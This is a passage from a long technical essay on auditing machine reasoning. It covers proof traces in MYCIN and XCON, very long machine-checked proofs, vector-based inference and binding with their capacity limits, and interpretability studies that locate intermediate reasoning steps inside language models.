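One reply to McDermott is that a larger store leaves less room for misreading. If it also included the fact that every P1 has wheels, P1 could no longer mean "poodle". But "wheels" is a symbol too, and people still have to connect some of the symbols to the world. MYCIN had surprisingly few of these links. Clancey points out that its knowledge base didn't even include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. Doctors supplied that themselves when they read the name. Clancey once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later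 thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

Names can also mislead readers, whereas a code like G0034 merely gives them no help. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (2024) tested how names affected people's understanding of automatically generated functions. For 12 functions, a basic language-model method had suggested four nonsensical names and eight misleading ones. On most of the questions, nobody who saw that method's names answered correctly. Some participants skipped the question, and some noticed a mismatch but trusted the name anyway. Others ignored the name and tried to work out the function's purpose from the code, but this worked in only one task. Participants who saw appropriate names did much better.

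A clear name can become ambiguous as a system grows. In MYCIN, "significance" gradually came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. Clancey observed that this didn't harm the program's performance, but it made the rules harder to understand and modify.

### Proofs too long to read

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that the positive whole numbers cannot all be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. The computation used 800 processor cores for about two days, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. If each byte were one character, a person reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to finish it.

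A computer can check a proof of this size, though not necessarily quickly. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes generating the proof again, split into a million cases, and checking it with a formally verified program. Finding the proof took 508 days of processor time, and checking it took 2,608. The checker required a more detailed format, in which the proof filled 389 terabytes, but it never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory.

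A proof can also be checked without being understood. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper. The Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis, but Torres notes that the checks don't explain the proof. A written version runs to 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

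De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. The Lean code isn't a proof by that definition, but it does establish that the hypothesis is true. Their objection is therefore best read as a complaint about missing understanding, and they are right about that.

Some of this length is avoidable. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs with mathlib, Lean's main library. Intermediate claims often shorten a proof because each claim is proved once and can then be reused. But they made 40% of the proofs in OpenAI's library longer, compared with 13% in mathlib.

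A reader who trusts Lean's kernel may also be able to skip the proof and read only the statement of what it proves. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the files for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to only 55.6 kilobytes. But the statements introduce 218 definitions of their own, often for concepts that already have a standard meaning, and a specialist has to compare each definition with that meaning. McDermott's warning applies here too, since a definition can have a familiar name without matching the familiar concept.

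A conclusion can also have too many proofs. This is a known problem with ontologies, knowledge bases that mainly describe classes and their relationships. A justification in an ontology is much like one of the minimal sets in de Kleer's labels, and the number of justifications can grow exponentially for the same reason. Suppose two routes lead from class A to class B, each consisting of two statements, then two more lead from B to C, and so on for 30 stages. The ontology has only 120 statements, but the conclusion that links A to the last class has more than a billion justifications.

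An auditor needs only one justification to confirm the conclusion, but removing a false conclusion means breaking every justification for it. In this example, two deletions would be enough, one on each route of a single stage, but they would be hard to find from a list of a billion justifications.

Real ontologies are usually less extreme. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020) describes an attempt to compute all the justifications for a collection of ontologies from a 2015 evaluation of reasoning programs, which ran out of memory on four of them with a limit of 23.5 gigabytes. In the remaining cases, a shortest-path method always gave a result equivalent to a brute-force search for the smallest proof. So it may be practical to show an auditor one small proof even when listing every justification is not.

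### How people read formal steps

A short proof may still be hard to follow, and experts disagree about what makes one easy. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews in which ten people who often work with description logics, the formal languages behind many ontologies, compared pairs of proofs. In one pair, five found the first proof easier, three found the second easier, and two saw no difference. The first proof contained a contradiction between a statement about "all" and a statement about "some". Those who preferred it found this kind of step easier to follow, while most of those who preferred the second proof liked it because it had no such step. Because the study collected preferences from only ten people, it can't show how often people misread a proof.

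Putting the logic into words may help less than expected. *STL* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants saw specifications in signal temporal logic, a language for specifying how a system should behave over time, as formulas, text or trees. Their performance did not differ significantly between the three formats. They tended to prefer text, and several stressed that it was important to show what the symbols meant. MYCIN's English translations may likewise have made its rules more pleasant to read without helping people understand them much better.

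Ordinary words can be unclear too. In Swartout's trials, the digitalis program asked whether a patient's renal function was stable. One user hesitated because the patient's kidney function was abnormal but not changing. Swartout explained that the answer was "yes", but a user who guessed "no" would have put a false premise into the record. XPLAIN did not address this kind of confusion.

Testing whether somebody understands a proof requires different questions from testing whether the proof is valid. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) compared an interactive format with a written proof and a chatbot. Its 16 participants had to describe proofs in their own words and put jumbled steps back in order without looking at the originals, tasks that a proof checker doesn't perform.

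### Rules that affect one another

In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a rule-based program called XCON to configure its computers. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or around 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC had developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. When rules change this often, engineers constantly have to predict what a change will do. The high rate of change isn't necessarily a sign of bad rules, because a program that configures computers has to keep up with new models.

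MYCIN's Rule 86 shows why it can be difficult to predict the effects of a new rule from old proof traces. Rule 86 suggests how an organism uses oxygen, but it applies only if all the ordinary rules have failed to settle the question. If someone adds an ordinary rule that settles it in some cases, Rule 86 no longer applies in those cases, even though nobody has edited it. Old proof traces show which conclusions used Rule 86 but not which of them the new rule will displace, so the engineer has to rerun the old cases and compare the results.

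The order of the rules also mattered. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which reflected only when people had entered them. If a doctor asked why one question came before another, the true answer was often just that the first question's rule had a lower number.

Clancey's remedy was to separate medical knowledge from instructions about how to use it. In NEOMYCIN, a reworked version of MYCIN, one general instruction is to pursue unusual causes if there are any, and the medical part of the system lists which causes are unusual. An engineer can change that list without touching the instruction. Clancey reports that reorganising the rules took many hours of consulting the people who wrote them, because the purpose of a condition was often unclear from the rule itself. He later noted another drawback. The more precisely a system specifies when to use a rule, the more information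 it needs before using it, so it may fail to use the rule where it would have helped.

### Tracing without understanding

The record remains traceable despite all these difficulties. A reader can still trace the conclusion about G43 to Fact 1, and a program can trace a proof with a million cases to its premises. The record is also still divided into steps and faithful, because neither property depends on whether anyone understands the result. A program can still check each step alone, but only for whether it follows from the rule, so a doctor has to decide whether a dying child should be an exception to the tetracycline rule.

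A complete record falls short most on repair, because that is the test where understanding matters in practice. Truth maintenance can withdraw exactly the conclusions that depended on a deleted rule. But an engineer who wants to replace the rule with a better one also needs to know what its author meant it to do, which a proof trace doesn't include.

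## How vectors carry out a chain of inferences, and what happens to the steps

A proof trace lists the rules it used, though it may not explain them. Vector addition can also get from "wrecker truck" to "needs oil", but the sum contains no list of rules. Because the addition causes this loss, it is possible to work out exactly what disappears and what is needed to recover it.

### Middle terms that cancel

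Summers-Stay represented "a implies b" by the vector −a + b. In logic, this statement means the same as "not a, or b". Subtraction behaves roughly like "not", and addition behaves roughly like "or" because the words near a + b usually include words near a and words near b.

Write w for "wrecker truck", e for "road vehicle with an internal combustion engine", p for "has pistons" and o for "needs oil". Adding the three rules from the truck example gives

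(−w + e) + (−e + p) + (−p + o) = −w + o

The middle terms e and p each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The result is the vector for "wrecker trucks need oil", which is the right conclusion.

Now suppose a maintenance manual offers another route. Wrecker trucks belong to a certain service class, s, and everything in that class needs oil:

(−w + s) + (−s + o) = −w + o

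This is exactly the same vector, so nobody who has only the result can tell whether the argument involved pistons or service classes, or how many steps it took.

The final vector doesn't show that any chain of inferences connects the premise to the conclusion. Anyone can subtract the vector for "truck" from the vector for "opera" to get −truck + opera, and nothing in the result marks it as a false conclusion. The cancellation that produces a conclusion also removes the intermediate steps. The provenance polynomials of Green and colleagues preserve a record of the facts used because they involve only addition and multiplication, so the variables that stand for those facts never cancel.

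The encoding discards the relations too. "Trucks need oil" and "trucks carry oil" both become −truck + oil, since the method treats every relation as plain implication. Summers-Stay's remedy was to limit each search to certain relations. For a question about causes, for example, the program would search only facts with relations such as "causes" or "has side effect".

### Searching for the missing facts

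Because the steps are not in the result, a program has to look for them in the store. Summers-Stay turned this into a problem of arithmetic: which few stored facts add up to −w + o? Let F be a table with one column for each fact vector, and let t be the target. The program needs a list of weights x such that

F x = t

with a weight of 1 for each fact in the chain and 0 for every other fact. The largest store in the experiments had 906,000 facts, and each vector had 300 numbers. That gives 300 equations with 906,000 unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions, most of which spread small weights over a great many irrelevant facts. The program therefore looks for a sparse solution, one in which nearly all the weights are zero. A standard method called LASSO does this by minimising

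‖F x − t‖² + λ Σ |xᵢ|

The left-hand term measures how far the sum is from the target. The right-hand term adds a penalty for each unit of weight used, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

One example asked which colours apples have. The target was −apple plus the sum of six colours, and the program returned these facts:

| Fact returned | Weight |
|---|---|
| Apples can be red | 1.00 |
| Apples can be green | 0.99 |
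| Apples can be yellow | 0.72 |
| The term "cordon bleu" comes from "blue" | 0.08 |

A successful search recovers the relations, because each column of F still belongs to a named fact in the store. It can therefore recover everything that the addition lost except the order of the steps, which is missing because the solver considers all the facts at once. To order the facts, the program draws a graph of all the entities involved. It gives the links that the solver returned a very low weight, weights every other link by distance in the vector space, and takes the path from start to finish with the lowest total weight.

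The numbered steps that an auditor reads are thus put together afterwards. This needn't matter if the auditor only wants to know whether the conclusion follows, as long as the checker looks up the relations again. But the auditor can't tell how the solver worked from the order of the steps in the proof.

The approach has a real attraction. An inference engine has to explore a branching tree of possible rules, whereas the vector method handles the whole chain in one calculation. The trouble is that it often fails. Summers-Stay tested it on facts from Cyc and ConceptNet, another collection of common-sense knowledge, using pairs of concepts that were known to be connected:

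| Steps in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains found among 906,000 facts | 100% | 65% | 37% | 35% | 22% | 30% | 31% |

Given enough time, an exhaustive search of the store would have found every chain the program missed. The small rise after five steps probably means little. Since all the pairs were connected, the test doesn't measure how often the program would offer a chain between unrelated concepts.

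A simpler experiment suggests one reason for the failures. Summers-Stay added the vectors for random words and counted how often LASSO's answer included all of them. With a dictionary of a million words, it did so for 88% of four-word sums, 52% of five-word sums and 1% of seven-word sums. With 100,000 words, the rate for seven-word sums was 83%. A bigger dictionary puts more vectors in the same space, so more wrong combinations add up to nearly the same total.

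Facts are harder to recover than words, since each one brings in two concepts. With large dictionaries, the program could not reliably find even two facts from their sum. Part of this difficulty is beyond any solver, because

(−a + b) + (−c + d) = (−a + d) + (−c + b)

For example, suppose the store holds four facts: trucks need oil, bicycles need air, trucks need air (for their tyres), and bicycles need oil (for their chains). The sum of the first two is identical to the sum of the last two, so you can't tell from the sum which pair was added.

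Better solvers help with the crowding. *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li, 2018) describes a solver that varies LASSO's λ from 0 to 1, collects every word that receives any weight, and keeps the 300 strongest candidates. This leaves 300 equations in 300 unknowns, so the solver can find the weights exactly. With 300-number vectors and a dictionary of 100,000 words, it could recover 36 words from a single sum, compared with five for LASSO with a fixed λ and two for picking the sum's nearest neighbours.

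The limit on how many words a program can recover from a sum is fairly sharp. For a dictionary of 10,000 words and vectors of the same length, theory predicts that a program can usually recover up to 41 words, but can count on perfect recovery only below 11. These figures don't show that chains of facts became easier to find to the same degree. No improvement in the solver can remove the ambiguity between the two pairs of facts about trucks and bicycles.

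### Gaps filled by resemblance

Suppose the program has to connect Michael Jackson to music. The store says that Michael Jackson is a songwriter and that musicians compose music, but not that songwriters are musicians. Summers-Stay used this case to show that the method can still return the two facts. Their sum is

(−Michael Jackson + songwriter) + (−musician + music)
= (−Michael Jackson + music) + (songwriter − musician)

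The vectors for "songwriter" and "musician" are close together, so the leftover, songwriter − musician, is small, and the solver accepts it as an error. A knowledge base that needs an exact match would return nothing. Summers-Stay expected this tolerance to be especially useful for merging stores built by different people. If one store contains the fact that bears eat grubs and another contains the fact that insects live in dead trees, the program could work out why a bear is digging in a dead tree, although neither store records that grubs are insects.

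For an auditor, however, the argument about Michael Jackson depends on a premise that nobody entered. The size of the leftover shows how big the gap is, but not which relation is supposed to bridge it. Here the missing premise is true enough to be harmless. But *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2017), a book chapter by the same researcher, lists "unsafe", "dangerous" and "hazardous" among the words close to "safe", so an argument that reached "safe" and continued from "unsafe" would also have only a small leftover. The chapter suggests building a separate vector for each concept that gives negative weight to its opposites. This would move such pairs apart but would not remove other kinds of misleading neighbour.

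Analogies can also fill gaps in the store of facts. The step from "bear" to "hiker" is very similar to the step from "shark" to "snorkeler", because both go from a predator to a tourist. The solver could use a fact about bears and hikers to complete an argument about sharks. Because the solver favors direct chains, these borrowed steps should appear only where the store is incomplete. An auditor would still find a fact about bears in a proof about sharks, with no rule to justify its use.

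If the program required a leftover of exactly zero, it would have no hidden premises, but it could no longer answer questions that a plain knowledge base can't. Marking each gap in the output would be a more useful compromise. When the program arranges the facts in order, any link on its path that is missing from the store must be a gap. The program could label that link "songwriter resembles musician" so that a person can decide whether the premise holds.

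Newer embeddings of whole sentences have a related weakness. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, tested whether the sum of two premises lies close to the conclusion that follows from them. It usually did, and correct pairs of premises scored well above random pairs. But pairs with one correct premise and one irrelevant premise often scored nearly as well, and a proof search has to consider many such pairs.

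The researchers then used the sums to choose premises in a full search for proofs. With embeddings from GPT-3, the search proved 49% of claims about school science and 41% of claims about everyday social norms. With a model that read both premises and the claim together, it proved 61% and 86%. Even counting shared words worked better than the embeddings on social norms, proving 48% of the claims. The sums did about as well as the joint model on a separate set of single-step problems, so they capture something about inference, but they seem too imprecise to plan a long proof. Their mistakes were still visible, because a language model wrote out each conclusion in words before the search continued.

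### Binding

The cancelling sum also suits only relations that pair each thing with exactly one other, such as "cows moo" but not "shops sell products." Summers Stay acknowledges that Horn rules with several conditions need other techniques. One candidate is binding, which joins two vectors into one from which either can be approximately recovered.

Binding also makes clear which concepts belong together. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) gives the example of a red circle and a blue triangle. If a program only adds the four vectors, it gets the same result as for a red triangle and a blue circle, but if it binds each shape to its colour before adding, the results differ.

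The most direct way to bind two vectors is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. Nothing is lost, but the result grows quickly. As Kleyko and colleagues explain in their survey, binding two vectors of length D gives D² numbers, and binding three gives D³. At a length of 300, that is 90,000 numbers for a pair and 27 million for a triple. Plate used circular convolution, which adds the products together in groups so that the result has the same length as the vectors that went in:

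zⱼ = Σₖ aₖ bⱼ₋ₖ

The positions run in a circle, so the one before the first is the last. Here is a made-up example with vectors of only four numbers:

```
truck     (½,  ½, ½, −½)     oil   (4, 0, 2,  0)
bicycle   (½, −½, ½,  ½)     air   (0, 4, 0, −2)

truck bound to oil       (3, 1,  3, −1)
bicycle bound to air     (3, 1, −3,  1)
sum                      (6, 2,  0,  0)
```

The first number for truck and oil is ½·4 + ½·0 + ½·2 − ½·0 = 3. Pairing trucks with air and bicycles with oil instead gives (0, 0, 6, 2), so the two arrangements are now easy to tell apart.

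To find out what the sum pairs with "truck", a program applies the approximate inverse of convolution, called circular correlation:

yⱼ = Σₖ truckₖ sumₖ₊ⱼ

This gives (4, −2, 2, 4), which is the vector for oil, (4, 0, 2, 0), plus noise from the bicycle pair, (0, −2, 0, 4). Without that pair, the answer would have been exactly the vector for oil, but only because these vectors for "truck" and "bicycle" happen to invert perfectly. With the random vectors that Plate used, even a vector recovered from a single pair contains about as much noise as signal, so its similarity to the original is only about 0.7.

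A program removes the noise with a clean-up memory, a list of known vectors from which it picks the one nearest to the noisy answer. The answer's cosine similarity is 0.71 with oil and −0.57 with air, so the program returns oil. But if the memory also contained (0, −2, 0, 4), that vector would score 0.71 too, and the program couldn't choose between them. As Kleyko and colleagues point out, the leftover counts as noise only because it doesn't resemble anything in the memory. Such coincidences are common when vectors have four numbers but very rare when they have thousands, because long random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles to each other.

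### How much one vector can hold

Every pair added to the sum brings more noise. If the vectors are random, the noise vectors from different pairs are nearly at right angles, so their lengths combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. With m pairs in the sum and cues that invert perfectly, the answer's similarity to the correct item is about 1/√m, which is 0.71 for two pairs, 0.32 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. Cues that don't invert perfectly add about as much noise as one extra pair. The answer's similarity to an unrelated item varies around zero by about 1/√D, where D is the number of components in the vector. The correct item stands out as long as 1/√m is comfortably larger than 1/√D, so the number of pairs the sum can hold should grow in proportion to D.

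Experiments agree with this. Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, added up random vectors without binding them and checked how many they could still detect. They required a similarity of at least 3/√D, for which the formula predicts a limit of D/9:

| Length of vector | Predicted limit | Measured limit |
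|---|---|---|
| 256 | 28 | about 25 |
| 512 | 57 | about 50 |
| 1,024 | 114 | about 100 |

A looser threshold of 2/√D roughly doubled the measured limits but also produced more false matches. Plate was more cautious. He estimated that a vector of 512 numbers could "comfortably" store three bound pairs drawn from about a thousand items, and he recommended such vectors for small, cohesive chunks of information and other kinds of memory for long lists.

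Recent work has improved on the simplest ways of reading a vector. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026), which describes a system that produces the vectors optically, also found that the number of pairs that could be stored reliably grew about linearly with vector length. The paper also tested a harder task, in which a program must identify three vectors from only the result of binding them. The largest number of combinations that the program could search reliably was about 10.9·D^1.56, where D is the vector length. For vectors of length 1,000, this formula gives roughly 520,000 combinations, or three lists of about 80 items each. An auditor who finds a bound triple such as truck, needs and oil would need this kind of search if none of its parts were known, but could recover the third part in a single operation if the other two were known.

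Researchers also measure capacity in bits. *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (2025) defines it as the largest amount of information that a program can decode from a vector. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (2023), Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues compared ten decoding methods on sequences of symbols packed into vectors of length 500. Several methods guess all the symbols, subtract the guesses to reduce the noise, and try again. This works well while most guesses are right, but wrong guesses add noise, so accuracy can collapse.

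The best methods recovered 1.40 bits per number with an alphabet of five symbols, up from 1.20, and 1.26 bits with an alphabet of a hundred, up from 0.60. They needed several orders of magnitude more computation than a simple comparison with the known vectors. Even at 1.26 bits per number, a vector of 500 numbers yields only about 630 bits, or roughly 80 bytes, which leaves little room for keeping records.

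Longer vectors reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. *Superposed Inference for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) packed two to ten queries into one vector of length 10,000 to save computation. When the queries were combined by plain addition, accuracy fell further with each extra query. Adapting the system to packed queries recovered much of the loss, and rerunning low-confidence queries individually recovered more.

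### Cleaning up after every step

Binding can carry out the truck's chain of inferences. A program stores the three rules as

s = w ⊛ e′ + e ⊛ p′ + p ⊛ o′

where ⊛ stands for circular convolution and the prime marks a copy of a vector with its numbers shuffled in a fixed way. The shuffling gives each rule a direction. Without it, asking what goes with "has pistons" would return a mixture of "road vehicle with an internal combustion engine" and "needs oil", because convolution gives the same result in either order. With it, the program can unbind "wrecker truck", undo the shuffle, and get a noisy version of "road vehicle with an internal combustion engine". It then uses that answer as the cue for the next step.

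If the program doesn't clean up an answer before using it again, the errors multiply. Suppose a vector of length 10,000 holds a hundred rules. The first answer has a similarity of about 0.1 to the correct item, ten times the typical similarity to an unrelated one. If the program uses that answer as the next cue, the second answer's similarity to its correct item is only about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is no better than chance. If the program cleans up the first answer before using it, the second answer's similarity is about 0.1 again. Plate describes the same trade-off for nested structures, where skipping the clean-up is faster but less accurate.

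Cleaning up the vectors for accuracy also makes the steps recoverable. Each clean-up replaces a noisy vector with a named item from a list. If the program records the name each time, it reproduces the knowledge base's trace for the truck, with the same three rules in the same order. This works because the clean-up memory is a set of discrete symbols. The program finds the matching concept's identifier and uses it to select the next rule, much as an inference engine does. Vectors can therefore support an auditable chain of inferences, but they do so by returning to symbols between steps.

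Kleyko and colleagues go further and call the ability to decode each part of a structure from its vector a "remarkable transparency", in contrast to the opacity of ordinary neural networks. They say it allows people to trace individual results. The claim is fair as long as the structure stays within the vector's capacity and a designer has supplied the list of items and the scheme for combining them. Networks that learn their own representations have no such list, although *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes how researchers try to build one by sparse recovery.

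The record is faithful only if the program continues from the cleaned-up vector. If it logs the nearest name at each step but continues with the noisy vector, the log may look sensible while the computation diverges from it. Clean-up can also hide an error, because when it picks the wrong item it passes on a perfect copy of that item, and nothing in the later steps shows that another item matched almost as well. A log should therefore include the similarity score and the runner-up. Plate's design already calls for a measure of strength alongside each answer, which should be low when the cue doesn't belong to any stored pair.

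An auditor can also test a decoded structure by rebuilding the whole vector from the recovered items and comparing it with the original, as Kleyko and colleagues suggest. With bound pairs, this catches mistakes such as assigning the truck's oil to the bicycle, but it doesn't work for a plain sum of −a + b vectors, because the wrong pairs add up to the same total.

In principle, the log could itself be a vector. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) points out that the number of copies of an item can record its position in a sequence. A program could add the first rule once, the second twice and the third three times, then recover the order from the weights. But doing this with the truck's original rule vectors destroys the conclusion:

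(−w + e) + 2(−e + p) + 3(−p + o) = −w − e − p + 3o

Because the middle terms now remain in the sum, it no longer equals −w + o. The program would need one vector for the conclusion and another for the record of the steps, and the second vector seems to offer an auditor nothing that a text file doesn't.

Bound vectors are easier to repair than the network that learned about chimpanzees and onions. A program can remove a rule by subtracting its vector from the sum. If the vectors are random, the other rules stay intact and become slightly easier to read because there is less noise. However, random vectors lack the similarities that made word vectors attractive. If "wrecker truck" and "tow truck" have similar vectors, storing a rule about one also stores most of it for the other, and subtracting the rule removes it for both. Similar items are also harder for the clean-up memory to distinguish.

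Subtracting a rule doesn't withdraw conclusions that the program has already drawn from it and stored elsewhere. To find those conclusions, the program needs the log of names and the kind of bookkeeping that truth maintenance systems do for a knowledge base.

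## Finding intermediate steps inside trained language models

A designer who binds vectors together knows which items went in and can use that knowledge to recover the steps. A language model learns its vectors in training, which provides no list of what went into them, so people auditing its reasoning have to work out what the vectors mean or rely on the reasoning the model writes down. Since 2024, researchers have shown that a model's vectors sometimes contain the intermediate steps of an inference, and that changing a step can change the conclusion. The recovered steps still fall well short of a proof trace.

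### Two facts in one pass

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin". That answer requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but the model wrote neither. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links them.

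A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a vector, called a hidden state, for each token and updates it in every layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called an MLP processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Any computation that connects Dallas to Austin has to happen during this single pass through the layers.

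A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might take two steps, with earlier layers getting from Dallas to Texas and later ones from Texas to Austin. Or it might have read so much text about Dallas, Texas and Austin that it can go straight to the answer. You can't tell which from the output. Pan, Liang and colleagues' survey of research on multi-step reasoning, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), explains that the fixed number of layers limits how long a chain a model can work through without writing anything.

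One way to look for Texas is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the name of the US state from the model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in some form, though the model may never use it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that a probe that does no better than guessing shows only that this probe couldn't recover the answer from that prompt and token.

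Decoding methods turn a hidden state into words without training a classifier. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. Patchscopes copies the hidden state into a different prompt, such as a list of names with short descriptions, and the model then writes a description of whatever the vector represents. If it describes Texas, the vector contained information about Texas, but as with a successful probe, this doesn't show that the model used that information to answer the original prompt.

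To show that a model uses an intermediate step, researchers have to change a hidden state partway through the computation and see whether the answer changes as they predicted. These interventions can mislead, because a large enough change may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Some early evidence came from two 2024 studies, which Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks review in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and found that models internally identified the singer. The evidence that models then used the singer to find the mother was weaker. Biran and colleagues located the bridge entity, such as the singer in that prompt, in early layers and the second step in later ones. Many wrong answers seemed to come from finding the bridge entity too late, with too few layers left for the second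 step. Copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues tried to recover the whole chain for a prompt. Individual neurons seemed a poor starting point because many appeared to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. A person can often label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

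For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later ones and drew the result as an attribution graph. They then removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas features activate a group of Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to "Austin" alongside this two-step route.

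The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the bridge entity to reach its answer, at least for this prompt. The test resembles changing one premise in a knowledge base and rerunning the inference engine. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, notably when the new entity wasn't a US state.

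The shortcut makes the reasoning harder to audit. For truck 43, the provenance polynomial recorded the two derivations of "needs oil" separately, and either was enough on its own. In the model, both routes add to the score for "Austin", so an auditor needs experiments to find out whether either alone would have been enough.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Each graph includes "error nodes", which stand for the difference between the imitation and the original model, and nobody can interpret them. The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why information moved from one token to another. Some of the indirect effects it predicts may not exist in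 the original model. An inference engine's trace avoids these problems because the engine writes the trace as it works. An attribution graph is a hypothesis that researchers have to test separately for each prompt.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the imitation may not always be necessary. The researchers traced computations through the original neurons of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first studied how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to account for nearly all of this behaviour. When the researchers replaced the activity of all the other neurons with its average, the model still gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. When they averaged the activity of those 200 neurons instead, the difference almost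 disappeared.

They then studied questions like the Dallas one and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Changing these neurons changed the answer. Using neurons removes the error nodes, since neurons are parts of the model itself, but someone still has to interpret each neuron and test how they work together.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

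In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models work through facts in order, which would let an auditor read off the steps by decoding the hidden states layer by layer. They used questions combining two, three or four facts, and applied Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became decodable in two small models, GPT-J and Llama 3. They included only questions that the model answered correctly and whose separate facts it could also recall.

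In Llama 3, the final answer often became decodable before the first bridge entity, especially in longer chains:

| Facts in the question | Questions with both entities decodable | Final answer decodable first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

On four-fact questions, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. An inference engine, by contrast, can't establish that truck 43 needs oil before establishing that the truck has pistons, unless it has another derivation.

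Liu and colleagues looked for the bridge entity at the token that names the question's subject, and for the final answer at the question's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole question. They suggest that the wording can activate likely answers before the model has worked out the bridge entities. For example, a question about the capital of someone's home country makes certain cities likely whoever the person is. Later layers then pick out the answer from the accumulated information.

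The inversion is less clear than it looks in the table. In GPT-J, the averages for four-fact questions show the expected order, with the first bridge entity at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. Patchscopes also produces noisy text from early layers, and this text may name a common country or city by chance. When the researchers kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, the average gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. A second filter, which chose the top 10% separately for each question, left a gap of 0.8 layers.

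The model's output may not depend much on the early answer either. Liu and colleagues corrupted activations at different tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Corrupting early layers at the last tokens had more effect than corrupting them at the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3, where the inversion is clearest. The early answer in Llama 3 could be mostly a by-product, while the model still computes at least part of the chain elsewhere.

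Llama 3 may still go through the intermediate steps, but the inversion shows that an auditor can't reconstruct a chain by listing entities in the order in which they become decodable. Decoding gives only the layer and token at which an entity appears, without the earlier steps it depends on, which a proof trace records for each line.

There is separate evidence that models skip steps. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which models built a decodable representation of the bridge entity when they reasoned through it, but not on questions prone to shortcuts. Without the shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. Failure to decode the bridge entity can therefore be a useful warning that a model may have skipped a step, even though decoding it doesn't establish the order of the steps.

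### Knowing both facts but failing to combine them

Models often answer a question incorrectly even when they can recall every fact it requires. Of the four-fact questions for which Llama 3 could recall each fact separately, it answered 275 correctly and 397 incorrectly.

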